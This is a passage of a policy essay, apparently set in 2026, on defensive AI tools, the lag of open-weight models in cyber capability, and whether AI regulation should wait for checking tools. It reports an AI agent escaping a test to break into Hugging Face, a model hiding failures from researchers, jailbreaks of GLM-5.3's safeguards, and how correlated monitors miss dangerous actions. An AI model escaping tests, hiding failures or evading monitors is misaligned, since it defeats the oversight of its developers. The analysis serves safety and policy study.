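A register of chips does nothing for a hospital whose attacker runs a model that anyone can download. The hospital needs defensive tools.

### Protection before danger

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) proposes a principle for responsible innovation, that society should develop protective technology before dangerous technology. Sandbrink and colleagues observe that most efforts at responsible innovation try to shape one technology at a time. But some technologies reduce the risks of others or replace them with something safer, as low-emission energy does for fossil fuels, so governments can also lower risk by changing the order in which technologies arrive. For instance, a government might fund broad antiviral drugs before easier ways to engineer viruses. They think the principle could guide research funding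 and regulation, and see particular promise for it in AI and synthetic biology. As they noted when they announced the paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had already set out the idea in his book *Superintelligence*.

AI is hard to sort into protective and dangerous kinds. A model that finds flaws in software helps whoever runs it, whether they want to fix the flaws or exploit them. Sometimes protection requires building the dangerous tool first, because no one can use a powerful flaw-finding model to repair code until it exists.

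Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, calls his version *defensive acceleration*, or d/acc. In *d/acc* (2025) he is enthusiastic about technology but worries that superintelligent AI could bring doom or permanently disempower people. He wants to speed up technologies that improve defence, and wants them to be decentralised and democratic. The largest defensive AI programmes in 2026 fit poorly with that last condition, because they gave the best defensive AI to a few chosen companies.

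*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) focuses on the people exposed to AI rather than the technology, and aims to reduce the harm a given capability causes once it has spread to a given extent. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) adds that the time to prepare is limited. Like Hanson, she starts from the falling cost of matching any fixed level of ability, and concludes that nobody can keep a dangerous capability away from criminals indefinitely. But there is a period, which she calls an *adaptation buffer*, when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can still prepare. Governments can lengthen it by modestly delaying the spread of a capability, or by forecasting the capability earlier.

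### How long defenders have

The *adaptation window* is the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model, which only its developer can run, and its arrival in an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run. Defenders are in time if

$$t_{\text{learn}} + t_{\text{repair}} + t_{\text{install}} < t_{\text{open}} - t_{\text{closed}}.$$

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, compared with three months from January 2023 to October 2025. To measure the lag on each day up to 28 May, Epoch looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model.

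The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that leading open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. It had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. CAISI, its American counterpart, has also estimated the lag, as has Epoch's Alexander Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

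| Estimate | Open-weight models | Kind of test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | The best available, January to May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short cyber tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Attack on a simulated network | Just under 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months |

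Epoch's figure is the most pessimistic for defenders, partly because its method counts an open model as caught up even if it does not score strictly higher than the closed one. Requiring a strictly higher score would increase the lag to six months. The lag would probably grow further on tests that developers cannot prepare for. *How far behind are open models* compares public with private benchmarks and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch also leaves out models that companies have not released.

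Even four months is plenty of time for a browser maker that ships an update every week, since it can release about 17 updates. Other defenders are slower. Suppose a water company needs two months to hear of a threat and find the money, three to replace old equipment and one to retrain its staff. It would take six months in total, which fits within a seven-month window but is two months too long for a four-month one.

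### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws) from start to finish by itself. Anthropic gave the model to trusted defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing rather than releasing it to the public, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

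In August the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3 with open weights. On ExploitBench, a test built on flaws in Google's Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). So on this skill the window lasted between four and five months. Anthropic, which has campaigned against Chinese developers, ran the comparison, but CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber work.

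The window closed suddenly. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) had examined Kimi K3, another leading Chinese model, using the same benchmark. Kimi K3 did not produce a full-control exploit for any of the 41 flaws, while the best American models did so for 20 on average. Yet it completed a simulated attack on a weakly defended company network in one of ten attempts. An average lag hides this unevenness, and a defender who had relied on July's exploit results would have had only weeks to prepare.

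Glasswing's defenders used the window to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, but that number doesn't show how many they would have found anyway. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reproduces a summary of a paper that compared 13 large American firms in the programme with 267 Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic excludes from it. The 13 disclosed about 120% more flaws as a result of taking part, roughly 36 extra per firm each month on a base of 29, or nearly 1,900 in total over four months. Compared with 26 large firms from outside China, the gain was about 40%, or about 600 flaws on the same base. Anthropic also chose the participants, and may have picked firms that were already about to improve.

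After a flaw is found, users remain at risk until the maker fixes it and they install the fix. Publishing the fix can temporarily increase the danger, because attackers can use it to locate the flaw. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 the fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users of its Firefox browser. The model built working attacks on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 of computing each.

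Building the exploit took between 12 and 48 hours. Firefox ships updates weekly, so an attacker who started on the day of a release would have at least five days to use the exploit before the next one. The delay between publishing a fix and shipping it is what matters here, and a four-month head start doesn't shorten it. Mozilla could shorten it by keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, or by shipping them faster. The same method failed against Chrome, though the researchers don't consider that strong evidence that Chrome is safe. They also reported a second flaw that the most recent attacks had needed, and Mozilla fixed it on 27 October.

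No disaster followed GLM-5.3's release at first. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in the early autumn that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos had leaked in April. A rush of critical vulnerabilities, known as "Black October", then followed, along with more reported hacks. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but admits he is nervous about it. He points out that an exploit is only one step in an attack and that emergency teams, though strained, were patching. The surge in disclosures also partly reflects defenders finding and reporting flaws, as they should. It is too early to say that the defences held, but the evidence so far suggests a hurried and expensive response rather than a collapse.

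Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took over a well-protected simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. If open-weight models follow 4 to 7 months after Astra's release on 3 September, one could do the same between early January and early April 2027. AISI published the result on 1 December, so organisations that first learned of the danger then had already lost three months of preparation time.

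They may have somewhat longer in practice. AISI had no human defenders watching the network, had turned off one important Windows protection, and later found a configuration error that gave the models a better start than intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still told organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

Fixing software flaws protects against both people and AI systems. A criminal using GLM-5.3 and an agent that has escaped from a test, like those that broke into Hugging Face, both need a flaw to get in.

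### DNA orders and misuse filters

Biology has a physical checkpoint that software lacks. Someone making a dangerous virus from a digital sequence usually needs DNA, and the companies that make it to order can compare each request with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This screening covers only one route to harm, but it works whichever AI model advised the customer, and it would also apply to an order that an AI agent placed by itself.

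Toner lists this kind of screening among the measures to scale up during an adaptation buffer, citing the screening rules in Biden's since-revoked executive order on AI. In 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, since OpenAI had said its models were close to giving such help. If open-weight models lag in biology about as much as they do in general, they would have caught up with those models within the year. This is only a rough estimate, because AISI warns against generalizing from its cyber results to other fields.

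Voluntary screening protects less than its coverage suggests, because one careless supplier can sell what all the others refuse to, so screening needs a law more than most defensive tools do. Among the other biological defences Toner mentions, a government can stockpile masks within months, but it can't count on developing a universal flu vaccine that quickly.

Filters act earlier, on the model itself, by blocking dangerous requests or answers. The developer can also monitor accounts and ban users. The quality of these safeguards varies greatly. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, but never got past those on Claude models. In that study, Anthropic was comparing a competitor's product with its own, but UK AISI and CAISI likewise found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber work.

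Even a good filter can block more defenders than attackers, because attackers are rare. Suppose a developer receives a million requests about security, 100 of them from attackers, and its filter catches 99% of attacks while wrongly blocking 1% of honest requests. It will block 99 attacks and 9,999 honest requests. A looser filter would let more attacks through, so companies instead vet some defenders and give them fuller access, through programmes such as Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak. Small organisations that haven't been vetted still face the strict filter.

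Filters mainly counter misuse by people, and only while the developer controls the model. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, no lab can enforce a guardrail once the weights are public. So filters can keep the adaptation window open but can't replace the repairs defenders should make during it. A filter could also stop an agent from taking a dangerous step nobody asked for, if the developer leaves it on during internal work. OpenAI had not done so before the Hugging Face attack.

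### Automated alignment research and guard systems

Alignment research tries to change a model's aims, which repairs, screening and filters leave as they are. Developers hope AI systems will do much of this research. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in August 2026 that automated research had mitigated ten target failures. They also compared it with the work of 28 human researchers, but added a caveat to the comparison.

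Mitigating ten failures is real progress on problems that someone has already identified and can measure. It is much harder to automate the search for failures that nobody has noticed, and hardest if the model being studied can hide them, as GPT-6 Astra sometimes could when OpenAI pushed it to. An automated researcher that optimises a score might also improve the score without fixing the underlying problem.

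This work mostly addresses unwanted action by the system itself. A model that does what its user wants is still dangerous if the user is a criminal. Developers can train it to refuse, but AISI notes that people with access to the weights can often easily reverse that training.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposes a different kind of protection, which he calls Scientist AI, a system designed to understand the world and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. Used as a guard, it would estimate the chance that an agent's next action causes harm, and block the action if that chance was above a limit. Bengio hopes that a system with no goals would have no reason to deceive people or to help the agent it guards. Scientist AI is still a proposal, so nobody knows whether developers can build a system that is free of goals and good enough at predicting the consequences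 of a frontier agent's actions.

Choosing the limit is also difficult. If agents take $n$ actions and the guard allows any action whose chance of harm is at most $q$, the expected number of harmful actions can be as high as

$$n \times q.$$

If the guard allows actions with up to a one in 100,000 chance of harm, a system that takes a million actions a day could take up to ten harmful ones a day. Keeping that below one a year would require a limit of about one in 365 million, and checking that the guard's estimates were accurate at that level would take an enormous number of trials. The true number would be lower because most actions are much safer than the limit, but the guard has to identify those actions correctly.

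A guard of this kind could stop an agent's unwanted actions and refuse a malicious user's instructions, but an attacker running an open-weight model would not install it.

### Can AI police AI?

Several of these tools rest on the hope that AI can monitor other AI faster than people can. *To defend against malicious AI* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) compares such defences to an immune system that learns normal activity and responds to abnormalities before any human notices. There is some evidence that this can work, such as how much OpenAI's review system caught when the company ran it on the records of the Hugging Face attack.

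It works best when the defender has the better model. During an adaptation window, defenders with access to closed models are months ahead of attackers who depend on open ones. But the advantage can be small. In tests by the evaluation company Vals, a restricted OpenAI model achieved about 81% of its objectives in simulated break-ins and an open-weight DeepSeek model 73%, according to Mediafax. Each attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with the OpenAI model, so an attacker using DeepSeek could try many more times on the same budget.

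Defenders have no such lead against a frontier model's own unwanted actions, because no stronger model exists to guard the strongest one, and the danger begins inside the developer's lab on the first day, before anyone else knows about the capability. Toner says that her strategy is for misuse and that she is much less confident it would help against loss of control. Automated alignment research has a related problem. Agents that can do it well can probably also help build more capable models, so a developer that automates its safety work may shorten the time it has to finish that work.

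The guard may also share the flaws of the system it guards, especially if the same company trained both on similar data. Suppose two monitors each miss a share $m$ of dangerous actions, and the correlation between their misses is $\rho$. Both will miss the same action with probability

$$m^2 + \rho\,m(1-m).$$

If each misses 10%, a second monitor gives these results:

| Correlation between the monitors' misses | Actions that both miss |
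|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 0.9 | 9.1% |

If the two monitors' misses have a correlation of 0.9, the second monitor adds almost no protection. METR faced this problem when it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to investigate an attack that involved a version of Sol. A weaker monitor that misses 20% of dangerous actions, but whose misses are unrelated to the first one's, would leave only 2% undetected. So a developer may be safer adding a weaker monitor from another company than another copy of its own best one.

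## Whether rules should wait for the tools

Most checking and defensive tools were unfinished in late 2026, and many people conclude that regulation has to wait for them. Their argument is short:

1. Rules for dangerous AI work only if people have the tools to check and counter dangerous systems.
2. Those tools aren't ready.

Therefore someone should wait until they are.

The premises don't settle whether legislators or developers should wait, so people who agree about the state of the tools can still disagree about who should. It makes sense to delay the rules if, until the tools are ready, clumsy rules would do more damage than unregulated AI, and to delay development if unregulated AI would do more damage than a halt.

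Holding back development is consistent with the premise that rules need tools. An order to stop is also a rule, but it mostly needs a way to spot very large training runs, which inspectors already had in late 2026.

The first premise is most convincing for rules about how an AI system behaves. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines a proposal by the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues to place legal duties on AI agents themselves, so that an agent would have to refuse an illegal order from its owner. The law could accommodate such duties, because Spain and Britain already place duties on things that aren't legal persons, including some investment funds. But an agent may learn to obey the law only while someone is testing it. Without ways to detect and counter that, the duty would reward agents for looking law-abiding. A rule about how much compute a developer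 may use doesn't have this problem, since it doesn't depend on the agent's honesty.

Investment funds also show how the law often deals with missing evidence. Hernandez Delgado notes that a Spanish fund can't operate until the securities regulator has reviewed its prospectus and risk controls. If the review takes a long time, the fund waits while the law on funds stays in force.

### Europe's postponement

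The European Union held back some of its AI rules because the bodies writing the technical standards were running late. Under the AI Act as passed in 2024, duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and lending would have started in August 2026, and duties for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices a year later. Companies needed the standards to know how to comply, so in November 2025 the Commission proposed, in its *Digital Omnibus on AI*, that the duties start only once it had decided that standards and other support were available, with a final start date in case that took too long.

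| Duties | Original start | Commission's proposal | Adopted start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 6 months after the Commission's decision, or 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after the decision, or 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |

Parliament and the Council kept the final dates and removed the Commission's decision because they wanted companies to know in advance when the duties would start. A company can't easily budget for a duty that begins six months after an unscheduled announcement. The amendment took effect in July 2026, days before the first of the original deadlines.

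Under the proposal, if the Commission had declared the standards ready on 1 January 2027, the duties for hiring software would have begun in July, five months earlier than they now will. But delays in the standards would also have delayed the duties, until the final date at the latest, and some of the experts who write the standards work for companies that have to comply. With a fixed date, a company gains much less by delaying the standards, since it may end up with a legal duty and no agreed way to meet it. It could still hope for another postponement, since legislators have already granted one.

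American writers call a condition like the Commission's a *sunrise clause*. Dickinson and Frazier (2025) recommend one in *How Not to Embarrass the Future* for any AI statute that legislators insist on passing. The law would take effect only once the agency had enough expertise, or once standard measurements or independent tests were ready. They argue that if an agency can't evaluate the documents a law makes companies file, the law produces paperwork and a false impression of oversight.

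The EU's delay means up to 16 more months of hiring and lending software without these safeguards. Delaying a rule is easiest to defend in cases like this, where data protection and discrimination laws cover some of the possible harm and a court can compensate someone who wrongly lost a job. The EU did not wait for finished standards with general-purpose models. Their developers' duties began in August 2025, and companies could follow a code of practice to show that they complied.

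### The Sanders–Casar pause

Senator Sanders and Representative Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the pause in the House bill covers systems that took at least $10^{25}$ operations to train, a threshold that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. Until the department was fully staffed and had set the required safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one.

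After the pause, companies would need the government's permission to develop or distribute covered models. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that the department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years.

Casar told reporters that the bill is aimed at recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The sponsors also say they are holding companies to their own promises. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Meta promised in 2025 to "stop development" and OpenAI to "halt further development" if their systems outpaced their safeguards, but neither took meaningful steps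 to keep those promises. This claim overlooks OpenAI's two-week pause in August, but OpenAI chose when that pause began and ended, so it does little to weaken the sponsors' case for a law.

The sponsors narrowed one definition before they introduced the bill. Their announcement summary, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined a superintelligent system as one that could match human performance across a broad range of tasks. The later press release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, requires the system to exceed human performance across most domains. Under the first wording, a court might have found some models already on sale illegal.

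The available tools could enforce only part of the pause. Counting operations can reveal a large training run, but fine-tuning needs far less compute. A fine-tuning job of $10^{22}$ operations, a thousandth of the threshold, would take about 42 minutes on 10,000 chips that each run at 40% of a peak speed of $10^{15}$ operations per second. Inspectors would probably need to be inside the company to notice it.

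Taken literally, the ban on modifying covered systems would also stop a company from retraining a released model to repair a broken safeguard. It would block much alignment research too, since researchers test their methods by changing models. The ban would therefore delay some of the work on the tools developers were waiting for. An exemption for safety research would solve this, but someone would have to stop companies from passing off capability research as safety research.

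The condition for ending the pause is also weaker than it sounds. The department would need staff, rules and a process for reviewing models, but nobody would have to show that the reviews could catch a dangerous model. President Trump told the United Nations in September that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in". If he chose the department's first head, that person could hire quickly, write lenient rules and end the pause within months. A Congress that refused to pay for a full staff could instead extend the pause indefinitely without voting to extend it.

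The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Democrats have since won both chambers, and Representative Yassamin Ansari wants a pause to be their top priority from the first day. Unfinished bills expire with each Congress, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce this one in January, and Trump could veto it.

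Sanders had already introduced a bill in March (U.S. Senate, 2026) that would impose a moratorium on building new data centres until Congress enacted a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI. That condition doesn't mention tools, so the moratorium would stay in force while Congress was deadlocked, even if every test and audit worked perfectly.

### The employees' letter

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier", as quoted by Lifland and colleagues. A government could do this without delaying any rule or model, so people who disagree about whether legislators or developers should wait could all support it. But if the government did nothing else, developers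 would keep building models while other people worked on the tools, much as they would if legislators postponed the rules.

A week later, Lifland and colleagues argued that the United States could make its own companies slow down immediately, with little preparation. They think more preparation would make the slowdown more effective and less costly, but isn't required. This conflicts with the letter less than it seems to, because the letter asks for an international effort, in which governments would have to check each other's laboratories, and the tools for that are among the weakest. For a domestic slowdown, the American government could send inspectors into the companies if Congress authorized it.

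The four options that Lifland and colleagues propose would generally take effect in order of how much preparation they need, starting with a simple pause and ending with a limit on each company's assessed risk. A government could skip the pause if catastrophic capabilities seemed far enough away.

This answers the first premise well, because at each stage the government would use a rule that its current tools could support, and it could improve those tools in the meantime. But the plan can't guarantee that the government will get past the first stage, because assessors might not improve or officials might prefer a rule that is easy to defend. A pause meant to last a few months could then continue for years.

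Some bills in Congress would build tools without making anyone wait. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would have the Energy Department set up an evaluation programme for advanced AI. Representatives Gottheimer and Lawler's Stop Rogue AI Act would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish voluntary guidelines for deploying AI agents safely, according to Common Dreams. The AI Kill Switch Act would instead require developers to maintain the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

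| Proposal | What waits | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| Sunrise clause | The rule | The agency, measurements or tests are ready |
| EU amendment | The rule | A fixed date |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Training, changing and releasing advanced models | A new department has its staff and rules |
| Sanders's March bill | New data centres | Congress passes a safety law |
| Pachocki's common limits | Development past the limits | People reach a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI |
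| Lifland and colleagues' plan | Development, at first completely | The government is ready for a more precise rule |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Nothing, until a government uses the tools | No date |

### What waiting is worth

People who want to delay rules often appeal to option value. In The Dispatch's *Is AI Moving Too Fast or Is Regulation?*, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute compares a regulator to a company that can make an investment but doesn't have to. The regulator can act now or decide later, when it will know more. He concludes that regulators should gather more evidence first.

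The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher developed the underlying idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry reached a similar result in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* the same year. They showed that comparing only average benefits makes an irreversible choice look better than it is, because the comparison ignores that the choice prevents people from using what they learn later. A developer who leaves a wild valley alone this year can still build there next year, but nobody can restore the valley after it is built on. So it can be right to wait even when building looks slightly better on average.

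Here is the same reasoning for a law. Suppose a permanent rule would bring a gain of 40 if some danger is real and a loss of 30 if it isn't, and the odds are even. Adopting it now is worth

$$0.5 \times 40 - 0.5 \times 30 = 5.$$

If a year of research would settle the question, legislators could wait and adopt the rule only if the danger proved real. Waiting would be worth $0.5 \times 40 = 20$, minus the expected harm from the delay. It is the better choice as long as that harm is below 15.

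Now suppose a company is deciding whether to publish the weights of a new model, which nobody can recall afterwards. Publishing would bring a gain of 10 if the model is harmless and a loss of 100 if it is dangerous, which has a 5% chance. Publishing now is worth

$$0.95 \times 10 - 0.05 \times 100 = 4.5.$$

If a year of tests would reveal which kind of model the company has, waiting is worth 9.5 minus the benefits lost that year. In this example, the company should wait if those benefits are below 5.

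Option value therefore supports delaying both a law that is hard to repeal and a system that could do permanent damage. Anyone who considers only one of these will confirm the view they already held. Arrow and Fisher were worried about people building too soon, but their idea is now used mainly to argue against regulation.

Waiting also has no option value unless someone is prepared to act on what they learn. In early 2025, Rinehart urged legislators to focus on actual harms and not "theoretical boogeymen". Since then, OpenAI's agents have broken into another company. That actual harm doesn't show which rule to adopt, but it is the kind of evidence he wanted legislators to wait for. Someone who still favours waiting should be able to say what would change their mind.

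### Acemoglu and Lensman's model

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model a new technology that is more productive than the old one and improves faster, but may turn out to be dangerous. If a disaster reveals the danger, some industries that have adopted the technology cannot switch back. A hypothetical planner decides when each industry should adopt it.

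The planner becomes less worried as time passes without a disaster. If the initial probability that the technology is dangerous is $\mu$, and a dangerous technology would reveal itself at a rate of $a$ per year, then after $t$ quiet years the probability has fallen to

$$\frac{\mu e^{-at}}{1-\mu+\mu e^{-at}}.$$

Starting from 50%, with $a = 0.3$, it would be 29% after three years and 14% after six. The planner therefore lets industries adopt the technology gradually, usually slowly at first and then faster. Companies left to themselves adopt it too quickly because they don't pay for all the damage they might cause. A single tax on all users helps but generally isn't enough, since the technology is riskier in some industries than in others.

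The model's best-known result is that faster improvement in a technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. A more productive technology brings larger benefits, which favors faster adoption. But Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the damage from a disaster also grows in proportion to productivity. If the potential damage is large enough, its increase outweighs the increase in benefits.

This result depends heavily on how damage grows. If a more capable technology were no more destructive, faster improvement would be a reason to adopt it sooner. The gradual path also depends on how society learns. In the basic model, society learns at the same rate however many industries use the technology. If people learn to control a technology mainly by using it, as Hanson argues, slow adoption would also delay that learning.

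For frontier AI, the model supports caution about use more than a pause in development. It assumes that the technology keeps improving while industries hold off on adopting it, and that a system nobody has adopted does no harm. But the attack on Hugging Face began inside a developer's own test, a case the model doesn't cover. The model also assumes a planner who never makes mistakes or writes a rule that outlives its purpose, so it doesn't address the concerns of people who fear bad regulation more than bad technology.

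### An illustrative calculation

A simple formula can include both fears. It compares imposing a blunt rule now with waiting for better tools. Waiting is better if

$$k + \lambda > p\,e\,D + F.$$

The left side is the cost of acting now, where $k$ is the cost of the blunt rule during the wait and $\lambda$ is the cost of being stuck with it afterwards. The right side is the benefit of acting now, which depends on the chance $p$ of serious harm during the wait, the share $e$ of that harm the rule would prevent, the damage $D$, and the value $F$ of any tools companies would develop because of the rule.

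The following numbers are invented. With $k = 10$, $\lambda = 5$, $e = 0.3$, $D = 1{,}000$ and $F = 0$, waiting is better only if $p$ is below 5%. Here is how that limit moves when the other inputs change:

| Change | Waiting is better if $p$ is below |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| The rule leads to tools worth 6 | 3% |
| The damage is ten times as large | 0.5% |
| The rule prevents 3% of the harm, not 30% | 50% |
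| Being stuck with the rule costs 50, not 5 | 20% |
| A stricter rule costs 60 and prevents 60% of the harm | 11% |

People dispute nearly all of these inputs. Nobody has a reliable way to estimate $p$ for a kind of disaster that has never happened. Developers' pauses suggest that $k$ is modest for a delay of a few weeks, but they are weak evidence about a halt of several years. Dickinson and Frazier would set $\lambda$ high. Some supporters of a superintelligence ban would set $D$ to the value of everyone's lives, which would make waiting the worse choice at almost any $p$ unless the rule would be nearly useless.

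The claim that tools aren't ready is mostly about $e$. If officials can't tell who is breaking a rule, the rule prevents little harm, and waiting can be right even when the danger is serious. But $e$ may be close to zero for a rule against deceptive models and much higher for a halt to giant training runs, so whether weak tools justify waiting depends on which rule legislators choose.

The length of the wait matters too. Suppose the chance of serious harm is 4% a year. Over one year, the original rule costs 15 and prevents expected harm worth 12, so it is better to wait. Over five years, the rule costs 55, because $k$ recurs every year while $\lambda$ is counted once. The chance of harm rises to about 18%, so the rule prevents expected harm worth slightly more than 55. Waiting is then no longer better, even though the yearly risk hasn't changed. If AI systems become more dangerous during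 the wait, the case for waiting disappears sooner.

### How long mistakes last

The best argument for delaying rules is that mistakes in law last. Dickinson and Frazier explain that companies reorganise themselves around a new statute, and that compliance staff then have a reason to defend it. They compare a lasting law on a particular AI technology to "pouring wet cement during an earthquake". One large state can also spread its mistake to others. California's furniture flammability rule became in effect a national standard, and manufacturers across the country used flame retardants whose health risks people understood only later.

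Early rules can also lock companies into early methods. In 2025 a legislature might reasonably have required developers to monitor their models' written reasoning. A year later, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become substantially less informative. Companies would have had to keep paying for the old method, and might have had less money and less reason to look for a new one. A requirement to show that supervisors can catch planted errors would have remained useful for much longer, because it doesn't specify a method.

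Dickinson and Frazier accept that sunset clauses and mandatory reviews could reduce the problem, but they doubt that American politicians will do the patient work these require. Their doubt is reasonable for Congress. California has done better, passing SB 53 in 2025 and a law on independent verifiers a year later. But the second law added to the first, and states may find it harder to repeal a duty than to add one.

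The absence of a law also creates habits that are hard to change. If companies spend several more years building businesses around unsupervised AI research, their investors and customers will defend that research as firmly as compliance staff would defend a statute. This is an example of Collingridge's dilemma, since a legislature that postpones a rule to keep its options open may find them too hard to use later.

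### Who declares the tools ready

The most serious objection to waiting is that the tools may never count as ready. A test that works on this year's models may fail on next year's, as METR found when its tasks became too easy for leading models. If models improve faster than the tools, the tools will fall further behind each year, and people who postponed the rules because the tools were weak will have a stronger reason to postpone them again.

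The people who judge whether a test is ready may also gain from delay. Developers know the most about whether a test works, and they can nearly always point to a real flaw in it. If the rules wait until the test is ready, every flaw developers find saves them money. If their models can't be released until the test is ready, they have a reason to help fix it, but they will also be tempted to call a poor test good enough.

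A pause on development also benefits some developers. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, as The Standard describes it, companies could not deploy covered systems that were still unreleased. Models already released could apparently stay on the market, so the leading companies would keep selling theirs while a newcomer with a comparable model had to wait. Some of those leaders might not want the new department fully staffed soon. Foreign developers outside the department's reach would also gain from a long pause.

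Legislators can limit these problems by deciding in advance what happens if the tools are late. They could set a fixed date, as the EU did, and write two versions of the rule. On that date, a crude version would take effect, such as a cap on the size of training runs. A more precise version based on tests would replace it once an independent body had shown that the tests caught dangerous models planted among safe ones. Developers who disliked the crude rule would then have a strong reason to help make the tests work, and nobody could avoid regulation by prolonging the argument over whether the tests work.

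## Rules that bring their own tools into being

In 1970, Congress ordered a 90% cut in the main pollutants from car exhaust by a fixed date, although carmakers had no proven way to achieve it. If the technology was late, a regulator could set a weaker standard for a year.

The law became the standard example of a technology-forcing rule. The National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) defines such a rule as one that requires technology already shown to work in experiments or pilot projects but not yet ready for the mass market. The regulator sets the required result and lets companies choose the method. Such a rule needs a demanding target, a deadline, a credible penalty, and a way to grant delays.

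### Why companies may not build the tool themselves

California first tried waiting for the tools. In the 1960s it required pollution controls on new cars only after regulators had certified two suitable devices, so that the first inventor wouldn't have a monopoly. Miller and Solomon (2009) explain in *A Brief History of Technology-Forcing Motor Vehicle Regulations* that this gave carmakers a reason to keep quiet about their own progress.

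In March 1964 the major carmakers said they couldn't meet California's new standard before 1967. Three months later the state certified four devices, all from independent firms, so the standard applied to 1966 models. In August the carmakers announced engine changes that would meet it in time. They used none of the four devices, and many of the independent firms gave up on the business.

The Justice Department sued the carmakers in 1969, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 not to compete on pollution controls. They settled that October. Even without a conspiracy, no carmaker had much to gain by introducing the controls first. According to Johnson's *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile*, Phil Myers, president of the Society for Automotive Engineers, wrote in 1970 that buyers would not choose to pay more for cleaner cars. California's policy was in effect a sunrise clause, so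 the companies that knew most about the tools benefited from having none to show.

A penalty changes that calculation. Suppose a tool costs $c$ to develop and the attempt succeeds with probability $r$. Success brings the company a direct benefit $b$ and saves it from a penalty $F$, which the regulator would otherwise impose with probability $q$. Trying is worthwhile if

$$r\,(b + qF) > c.$$

With $c = 100$, $b = 20$ and $F = 1{,}000$, a company with an even chance of success will try if it thinks the penalty is more than 18% likely. If its chance of success is one in ten, it will try only if it thinks the penalty is more than 98% likely. Threats therefore work badly when the technology is unlikely to work, because the company expects to pay for both the research and the penalty.

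A delay clause can help here. If the regulator excuses everyone who has made an honest effort, a company escapes the penalty by trying, and the condition becomes

$$r\,b + qF > c.$$

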